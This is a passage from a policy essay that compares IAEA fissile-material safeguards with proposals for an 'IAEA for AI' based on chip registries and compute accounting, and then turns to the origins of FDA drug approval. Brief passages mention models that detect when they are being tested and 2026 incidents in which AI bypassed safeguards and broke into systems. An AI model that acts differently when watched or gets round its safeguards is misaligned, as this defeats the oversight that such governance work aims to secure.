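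Those delays are relevant to the premise about timing, since five countries had tested nuclear weapons before governments agreed on comprehensive safeguards. The agency had time to improve because fissile material is hard to produce, which made building a bomb slow and difficult for everyone who came later.

### Why fissile material is a chokepoint

In a nuclear explosion, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. Only a few isotopes, or varieties of an element that differ in weight, can sustain this reaction fast enough, most importantly uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Bomb designers can vary almost everything else, but they all need fissile material of this kind. That makes it a chokepoint, an essential input that few can supply and others can monitor.

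Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosion, and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants have to separate them by their slight difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. The IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched once it reaches 20 per cent uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent.

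Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors make it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, but it remains in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing means dissolving the fuel and separating the plutonium, which workers have to do by remote control behind heavy shielding.

Enrichment and reprocessing also have civilian uses, so inspectors cannot treat every plant as a weapons factory. Both are expensive and slow, even for a rich country working openly. In 2023 Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was 25 years late, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023). The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects it to recover no plutonium in the current fiscal year. A weapons programme would face less difficulty than Rokkasho because it could use a far smaller plant.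 But Iraq worked in secret for about a decade, tried several methods of enrichment, and still did not have enough material for a bomb.

The work also leaves evidence, because it requires specialised equipment, much of which Iraq had to buy abroad, and can release traces that inspectors detect by wiping surfaces or sampling rivers. But a centrifuge plant can be small enough to hide. According to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the Additional Protocol could not guarantee the discovery of every secret site.

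### Counting plutonium

The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. It defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a prepared country would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, and aims to detect a diversion within a set time.

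| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make components | Standard detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
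| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's detection goals are loose for the most dangerous materials. A country that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could have bomb components ready within the month, though it would still have to assemble the bomb. The IAEA's "significant quantities" may also be too large. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which its budget would not easily allow (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*).

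At most reactors the accounting is simple, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. At a reprocessing plant, plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid or powder, and someone has to measure it. The plant's operator periodically compares what should be there with what is there. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

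Here $P_B$ is the stock at the beginning of the period, $X$ is the material added, $Y$ is the material removed, and $P_E$ is the stock measured at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and sends out 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator measures only 560 kg, the MUF is 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects measurement error with a standard deviation of about 1 per cent. On 8,000 kg, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A shortfall of 40 kg is therefore well within the ordinary error, and the accounts alone cannot show whether any plutonium was taken.

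On the same figures, inspectors who wanted to keep false alarms down to 5 per cent would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg, or 1.645 standard deviations. An operator who diverted 8 kg would then set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for one who diverted nothing. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion only if it reached about 263 kg, or 3.29 standard deviations. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990, with a slightly smaller throughput, and got 246 kg. The IAEA still listed the 1 per cent error in 2022.

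Counting more often makes a sudden loss easier to detect. In one week the same plant would handle about 154 kg, and a 1 per cent error on that is only 1.5 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out. But a full count takes about a week, so in practice the operator has to estimate what is in the pipes while the plant is running. Someone who took 150 grams a week would also be much harder to notice.

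Besides auditing the accounts, inspectors use cameras and seals and check that a plant matches its declared design. An operator would have to get the plutonium past all of these, so an uncertainty of 80 kg does not make the diversion of ten bombs' worth likely. But the agency cannot rule one out using the accounts alone, and has to depend on other evidence and on the operator's cooperation. Members of the team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho named "open and full cooperation" as the most important reason for their success, but a country planning a bomb would be unlikely to offer it.

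### Plutonium that went missing

Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, collected cases in which the measured amount of nuclear material did not match the records. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the plutonium shortfall had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator said the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment, but refused to cut the equipment open until an American campaign group publicised the problem. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and by November 1996 had reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kg.

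At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, enough for more than 20 significant quantities. Nobody noticed for about eight months. The first sign was a mismatch in the plant accountants' figures rather than a reading from the safety instruments. The accounting helped reveal the leak, but far too slowly to meet a one-month detection goal.

Neither case involved a known theft, and both happened in friendly countries with nothing obvious to gain by delay. Even so, an ambiguous shortfall gives everyone a reason to wait, and Lyman criticizes the authorities for letting such discrepancies go unresolved for years without treating them as possible violations.

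### Iraq

The IAEA cannot punish the violations it detects. It reports them to its member states and the UN Security Council, which decide how to respond (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*). Any of the Council's five permanent members can still veto a response, as Baruch had feared.

Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972, and inspectors visited its declared stock of highly enriched uranium twice a year. After the 1991 Gulf War they found that stock untouched, but Iraq had been running a weapons programme elsewhere. The programme had apparently begun in 1981, and it included an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned as inefficient after the Second World War. An Iraqi scientist who defected in early 1991 revealed that Iraq was using this method. The head of the UN's special commission estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within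 12 to 18 months.

Iraq also planned to seize its declared uranium immediately after an inspection and make a single bomb before the next one. Fischer thought the plan implausible, but it exploited a real weakness in a fixed inspection timetable.

The agency then had its greatest success at stopping a programme, which depended on powers it has nowhere else. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council required it to let inspectors go anywhere without notice, copy any document and destroy what they found. Iraq still resisted, and in September 1991 its officials held an inspection team in a car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand over documents. By September 1994 the agency had made 634 visits to 151 sites and supervised the destruction of more than 1,900 pieces of equipment.

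In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies distrusted this finding and invaded that month, but their own searches later found no such programme.

### North Korea and Syria

Detection succeeded in North Korea. In 1992 the agency analysed samples from the country's reprocessing site and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the agency reported the country to the Security Council. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's known plutonium production for about eight years. Fischer wrote in 1997 that the threat had been "contained". North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

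The agency missed the violation in Syria. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert in September 2007, and Syria cleared the site before letting inspectors visit the following year. In 2011, nearly four years after the strike, the agency concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

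### Iran

Iranian whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret enrichment work in the early 2000s. Inspectors confirmed violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year from having enough material for a bomb, which would give other governments time to respond. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

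On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also ended the inspections the agency had used to track Iran's uranium.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the attack began. If all of it was at that level, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot say how much is left or where it is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the agency also does not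 know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. The uncertainty in the reprocessing example above was also ten significant quantities, but it came from imperfect instruments, whereas in Iran the agency had measured the stock and then lost track of it.

Miles Brundage points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that few people doubted the agency's main findings about Iran, but the country was bombed anyway. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium far more easily than they can establish whether a government has made that decision.

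Attacks hit Iran's nuclear sites again in the war that began on February 28, 2026, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. At that meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Iran is legally obliged to give inspectors access, as the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had told the Security Council in October. But Iran has some reason to fear that a list of what survived would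 be used to choose targets, and the IAEA cannot promise that nobody will bomb the sites its inspectors visit.

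## An IAEA for AI and the control of computing chips

Building a nuclear bomb requires fissile material, and every frontier model so far has been trained on a huge number of advanced chips. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" hope inspectors could track those chips and what companies do with them, much as the IAEA tracks plutonium and uranium.

### From OpenAI to the United Nations

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could require audits, inspect systems and restrict how companies released them. The following month António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he favoured an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

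These early proposals lacked detail. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, pointed out that critics had attacked the idea of an IAEA for AI before anyone had set out a substantive version of it. He proposed one in which governments build the agency in stages and use access to chips to make countries cooperate.

The AI break-ins of 2026 revived the idea of an IAEA for AI. On September 21, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By the next day 21 countries had signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI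 control call*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then appealed at the UN for global cooperation, while President Trump rejected a global approach (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

In October about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. On November 23 Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. Such a framework would be looser than the agency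 he favoured in 2023.

### Setting standards, verifying and enforcing

An agency could write the rules, check whether anyone is breaking them, or punish those who do. The IAEA does the first two and leaves punishment to governments and the UN Security Council. Proposals for an AI agency often don't distinguish between these three roles.

| Proposal | Standards | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
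| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | Safety standards for the largest projects | Inspections and audits | Limits on release, with no account of who would impose them |
| Belfield, 2024 | Shared rules that grow out of national ones | Remote monitoring, then inspections | Members refuse to sell chips to countries that do not comply |
| Leaders' statement, September 2026 | Yes | The institution would "enable" it | None mentioned |
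| 400 scientists, October 2026 | Rules for containing models during tests | Independent oversight and a registry of incidents | No stated penalty |
| Guterres, November 2026 | Common baselines | Common methods and independent oversight | Left to negotiation |

News reports can make a proposal sound stronger than it is. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) has "enforce" in its headline, but the body it describes would set standards and keep a registry. Stanciuc writes that the institution in the leaders' statement would "verify compliance", whereas the leaders wrote "enable verification". An institution could enable verification just by agreeing on methods for national inspectors to use.

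Verification also covers two tasks. One is to check that companies have declared all their large training runs, which is close to what the IAEA does with nuclear material. The other is to check that a model is safe, which accounting cannot do. The tests that might do it are still unreliable because newer models often infer that they may be in a test.

The accounting would be valuable even without the safety tests, because a developer has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. Guterres similarly warned in September that isolated, unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

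### Belfield's staged design

Belfield starts with national rules. At first, a company would tell its government before a very large training run. Later rules would also require a risk assessment, and eventually the company might need approval before starting. An International AI Agency would then grow out of cooperation between government testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Once these bodies agreed on the best way to test for a danger and all used it at home, they would in effect have an international standard.

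The agency would first compare what companies had published with what they had promised. It would then add remote monitoring and, finally, visits to data centres, where inspectors might check randomly chosen chips for tampering. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology it oversees and share the benefits, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would play the part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would introduce it in four steps:

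1. They give each advanced chip a unique identity and record every transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. They hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. They require features in the chip itself, such as a way to prove its location, a limit on how many chips an owner can link together, or a lock that slows the chip down unless it keeps receiving permission to run.
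4. They refuse to sell large numbers of chips to any country that does not meet the agency's standards.

The location check depends on the speed of light. An auditor sends the chip a coded challenge and times the response. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be less than 300 km away.

Refusing to sell chips could be an effective penalty because stockpiled chips soon become outdated, so a developer has to keep buying new ones to stay at the frontier. Plutonium-239, by contrast, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a country that has separated enough for a bomb has little to fear from an embargo.

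### Counting compute

The case for inspecting compute has four steps:

1. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of operations.
2. Only a few companies can make the necessary chips.
3. A data centre that holds enough of them is too large to hide.
4. Inspectors can therefore account for compute as they account for plutonium.

There is good evidence for the second step. Belfield reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods he looked at has between six and 59 makers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips used for AI. The most advanced AI chips also make up only about one in every 400,000 chips of all kinds.

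Brundage also thinks that chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, noting that there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. That comparison is less fair than Belfield's, because it counts the suppliers of one technology but the owners of the other. Many more companies could misuse the chips than can make them.

The third step holds for the biggest projects. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Belfield expected another increase of the same size to be possible by 2030. The data centre for a training run of that size would need 5 gigawatts, about as much electricity as a city of a million people.

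How long a training run takes depends on the number of operations $C$, the number of chips $N$, the speed of each chip $r$, and the share of that speed $u$ that the developer can use in practice. Take 100,000 chips that can each do $10^{15}$ operations a second, at 40 per cent use, and a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations:

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times r \times u} = \frac{10^{26}}{10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

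With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 289 days.

Chips are fairly easy to count because they are separate objects, like the numbered fuel assemblies at a reactor. Belfield thinks random checks would probably catch anyone who diverted enough of them for a frontier training run. If 10,000 of 100,000 chips were missing, for example, an inspector who tried to locate 30 chips picked at random from the inventory would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

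Computation is much harder to count than chips, and is more like the plutonium in a reprocessing plant's pipes. In a year the same data centre could carry out about $1.26 \times 10^{27}$ operations, enough for 12 runs at today's threshold of $10^{26}$. To hide one of them, its owner would have to disguise only 8 per cent of the year's operations. At a site big enough to complete Belfield's 2030 run in 100 days, a run at today's threshold would be about one part in 7,000 of the year's operations. Inspectors could still notice a run that used most of such a site, but would struggle to detect one that small.

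Belfield describes a technique that might help, in which an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects trade secrets. But chips that serve ordinary customers are busy too, so the auditor would still depend partly on the owner's records.

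Inspectors would also have to work quickly. If they visited once a month, in line with the IAEA's detection goal for plutonium metal, the 29-day run could be over before they arrived.

### A significant quantity that keeps moving

The IAEA's critics think that 8 kg of plutonium is too high a figure for a significant quantity, but the physics of a bomb does not change from year to year. The compute needed for a given AI ability does change, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If the requirement starts at $C_0$ and halves every $h$ years, then after $t$ years it is

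$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

The table shows what happens if it halves every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. It uses the same chips as before.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{26}$ | 100,000 |
| 2 | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 25,000 |
| 4 | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 6,250 |
| 6 | $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ | about 1,600 |

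Faster chips would further reduce the figures in the last column. Brundage thinks that inspectors could keep track of the world's ten largest data centres, since each costs billions of dollars, but that the top 100 would be much harder to track and the top 1,000 harder still. In a few years, a much less conspicuous site will be able to produce an ability that only a top-ten site can produce today.

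Belfield expects regulators to raise the threshold over time, so that it covers only a few systems. That makes sense if the main worry is the newest models, whose abilities nobody knows yet. But the same threshold couldn't also keep a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, away from terrorists. For that, regulators would have to lower it every year, and they would soon be inspecting a great many harmless projects.

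It is also unclear where to set the threshold. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. If so, no amount of compute corresponds to "enough for a bomb", and any threshold an agency sets will be partly arbitrary.

Belfield assumes that AI capability will continue to come largely from ever bigger training runs. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread a run across many sites. Developers can also improve a model after training, and a count of training operations would not reflect those improvements.

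### How many developers there are

Belfield thought governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. That still looks right for the most advanced models. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In September, the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from only six companies, including Nvidia.

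The "few actors" precondition starts to fail just below the most capable models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are only some months behind. An inspectorate could therefore supervise everyone with a given ability only for some months, until someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. That time could be useful, for example to repair software before attackers have the same tools, but it is far shorter than the decades that nuclear safeguards provided.

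Existing export controls show how well governments can control chips. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China as evidence that chips get past even tight controls. In 2024 Belfield wrote that most assessments found the smuggling relatively small. Neither gives a figure. By the calculation above, a few hundred smuggled chips would be too few for a frontier run, but 10,000 could complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in less than a year.

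Developers may not need to smuggle chips, since Chinese laboratories have already used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Unlike plutonium, which a bomb-maker must physically possess, chips can be used from another country, so a registry of their locations would not show who is using them. Belfield proposes that governments require reports of large foreign cloud computing jobs. The United States has gone further with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

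The rule may have a real effect. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, chips are a chokepoint, but cutting off access to them slows a capable developer without stopping it.

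Predictions differ on how long the chokepoint will last. AI Frontiers expects Chinese companies to catch up eventually, especially since export controls give them a strong incentive. Belfield thought a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away, because the present one took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Even if he is right, an agreement that relies on denying chips to China gives China a reason to build its own supply chain faster.

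### Copies need no chokepoint

A developer needs an enormous data centre to train a model, and inspectors can see that training. But the model only has to be trained once. The result is a file, and anyone who gets a copy can skip the training.

Running the copy takes little compute compared with training. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. A model with 100 billion active parameters could write 10 million tokens with about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, one fifty-millionth of a training run of $10^{26}$ operations.

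Copying also defeats the basic method of nuclear accounting, which detects stolen plutonium by measuring how much remains. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original on the server, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

Preventing theft is therefore at least as important as counting chips. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield noted that, as of 2024, no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. An inspectorate could demand better security, but it could not stop a developer from deliberately publishing the weights unless its rules also forbade that.

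One of the main objections in Afina and Lewis's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) is that AI, unlike fissile material, is essentially software and would be difficult or impossible to contain. Belfield replied that although a trained model may be intangible, making one takes expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. Both arguments are right, but about different stages. Inspectors could watch companies develop a new model, but they would have much less control over it once copies got out.

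Chip controls might still limit how widely people used copies of an AI model. A person can run one copy on modest equipment, but running millions at once takes large data centres. Chip controls therefore protect better against dangers that require many copies than against those that require only one copy and a determined user.

### Whether governments agree on the danger

Afina and Lewis also argued that governments founded the IAEA out of a well-grounded fear of nuclear war, while in 2023 there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They worried that hypothetical disasters were drawing attention away from harms AI was already doing. Wasil, who is more sympathetic to international control, likewise noted that experts still disagreed about whether and when catastrophic threats from AI would appear.

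Belfield saw more agreement, at least on the point that frontier models could threaten national security, and he expected testing to settle much of the remaining disagreement. Testing has since produced plenty of evidence, some of it by accident. The leaders who signed the September statement cited AI that had bypassed safeguards and broken into real systems.

But the same evidence has not convinced everyone. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter and has argued that the incidents mainly show engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

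Brundage points out that an agency needs less agreement than this dispute suggests. Hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. Governments could agree on a few minimum standards against such dangers and let an agency audit everyone with very large amounts of compute. Each developer would then know that its rivals were meeting these standards, which would ease some of the pressure to cut corners on safety.

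### Who would enforce the rules

Wasil uses another inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to show what happens when a powerful country objects. On paper the OPCW has stronger inspection powers than the IAEA, including the right to inspect at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 it suspended Syria's privileges for violating the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia, Syria's ally, was able to block anything harsher in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. When Wasil wrote that November, the OPCW had still not officially investigated.

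An AI agency that relied on the Security Council would have the same weakness, because the United States and China both have a veto. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, wants governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons. She accepts that the council's paralysis is a problem but has not promised to seek changes to its permanent membership, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026).

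Belfield's chip agreement bypasses the council, because the countries that control the supply of chips can stop selling them. This is the most original part of his design, and it would give an AI agency a sanction that the IAEA has never had. He names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the five places that matter. Of these, only the Netherlands is on the Finnish president's list of signatories to the September statement.

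The sanction would work best against countries that import chips and cannot make their own. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates, which signed the statement. The sanction would do far less to restrain the two countries that lead in AI. China is already under export controls, and Belfield thinks it would probably be outside the agreement, although the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access to chips. The United States would be the leading member, so its partners would have to threaten their own ally to discipline it.

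American AI companies seem to want an American body. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published plans that included independent testing and a US-led organisation, though they disagreed about the US government's role. Such a body might be quicker to set up than a global one, but China would have little reason to accept its findings as neutral. Brundage considers both that kind of credibility and access to data centres essential.

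Even cooperation between allies depends on the US government. Until October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. Belfield had made such testing the first stage of his plan and expected it to be under way across a network of allied institutes in 2025.

### Whether an agency could come in time

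Belfield says building these institutions may take years or decades. The IAEA did not have its model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded. Guterres's one-year deadline is for a framework, which governments would still have to turn into an agency with inspectors and a right of entry.

An agency also needs enough warning to act on what it finds. The nuclear deal with Iran was meant to give other governments about a year's warning. Brundage thinks the equivalent for AI could be months, but that some dangerous changes might take only hours, minutes or seconds. For instance, a company could switch off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research, and counting chips would not reveal it. He suggests inspectors may eventually need trustworthy AI auditors to keep up.

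A temporary agreement can still be worthwhile. Wasil expects compliance to rise and fall, as it has with nuclear and chemical weapons, and thinks the aim should be to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI. He imagines an international laboratory working on the problem for 10, 30 or 50 years while inspectors look for unauthorised projects elsewhere. More efficient algorithms could make even 10 years difficult, because inspectors would have to search smaller data centres each year.

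Some chip controls could start much sooner than a full agency. The United States already licenses exports of advanced chips, and a registry could begin with reports from six large companies that can track what they sell. Governments would then know which companies have enough chips to train a new model, though the registry would not stop anyone from copying an existing one.

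## The drug disasters behind FDA approval

Nuclear inspectors check material that already exists, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a new drug before it goes on sale. Congress established this premarket approval in two stages, in 1938 and 1962, each soon after a drug disaster.

### What the 1906 Act left out

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded products and left enforcement to the Bureau of Chemistry, a small government office. Harvey Wiley, the chemist who had campaigned for the law, expected his staff to explain violations to companies, which would then correct them, according to *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (Junod, 2018). Penalties were mild. After the bureau found in 1916 that Clark Stanley's snake oil was mostly mineral oil, Stanley paid a $20 fine.

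The Act did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that its ban on misbranding did not cover claims about what a drug could treat. Congress amended the law the next year, but only to ban claims that were both false and fraudulent. The maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold for diabetes, was acquitted under this amendment, although a diabetic who took Banbar instead of insulin would die.

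By the 1930s the bureau had become the FDA, which put Banbar in an exhibition of products that the law had failed to stop. The exhibition also included Radithor, a radium tonic that slowly killed the people who drank it. A reporter named the collection "The American Chamber of Horrors", according to *Part II* of the FDA's official history.

### The 1933 bill

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, asked a group of officials and lawyers, including the law professor David Cavers, to write a new food and drug law. Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* recounts that Senator Royal Copeland introduced their bill on June 12, 1933, without having read all of it. Congress finished work on the legislation five years and a day later.

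Medicine makers wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a misbranded product in many places at once, and in 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 for an amendment that usually allowed only one seizure. Publishers feared for their advertising revenue. Apple growers objected to limits on the lead and arsenic their sprays left on fruit. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of drug advertising, and in June 1936 the House sided with it 190 to 70, which killed the bill for that Congress.

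The bill did not contain premarket approval, so none of these fights was about it. Cavers thought a licensing system would protect consumers much better, if it was feasible. But he was sure Congress would not have accepted one, and he doubted that the science was ready.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and valuable treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison that causes kidney failure. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance in its laboratory, but not for toxicity (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). The finished product was 72 per cent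 diethylene glycol, according to Global Health NOW. Medical journals had already published studies of the solvent's toxicity, and a few animal tests would have shown it.

The first of 633 shipments left in early September. On October 11 doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association (AMA) that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide product had killed several patients. The AMA's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association immediately warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard about the deaths on October 14 and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the product. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made. The unrecovered product killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

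Investigators could trace the deaths to a single ingredient in one maker's product, and causation is rarely that clear. But the FDA had much less power to act on the finding, because it was legal to sell an untested, poisonous drug. The agency could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to recover it. Prosecutors could bring only minor charges under the 1906 Act, although victims' families had collected more than $150,000 in damages a year later, according to Time's *Medicine* (1938).

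### The 1938 Act

Within months of the poisonings, Copeland introduced a separate bill that would have barred companies from selling a new drug unless the government had issued a finding that it was "not unsafe for use". The Senate passed the bill without debate. Congress then put a milder version into the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938.

Section 505 of the Act, as passed by the U.S. Congress (1938), worked like this:

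1. A company sent the government full reports of its safety tests, along with the drug's composition, its proposed label and a description of how the company made it.
2. The government could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe.
3. It could also postpone its decision, but only until 180 days after the company had applied.
4. If it did neither, the application took effect on the 60th day and the company could start selling.

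The company therefore had to supply the evidence, but the agency had to object in time. The company did not have to show that its drug worked.

### How much the poisonings changed

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin's study of the 1938 Act, starts from a common explanation of such laws, the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event stirs up public opinion and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. The FDA's history follows this narrative, crediting the outcry with both reshaping the drug provisions and getting the bill through Congress.

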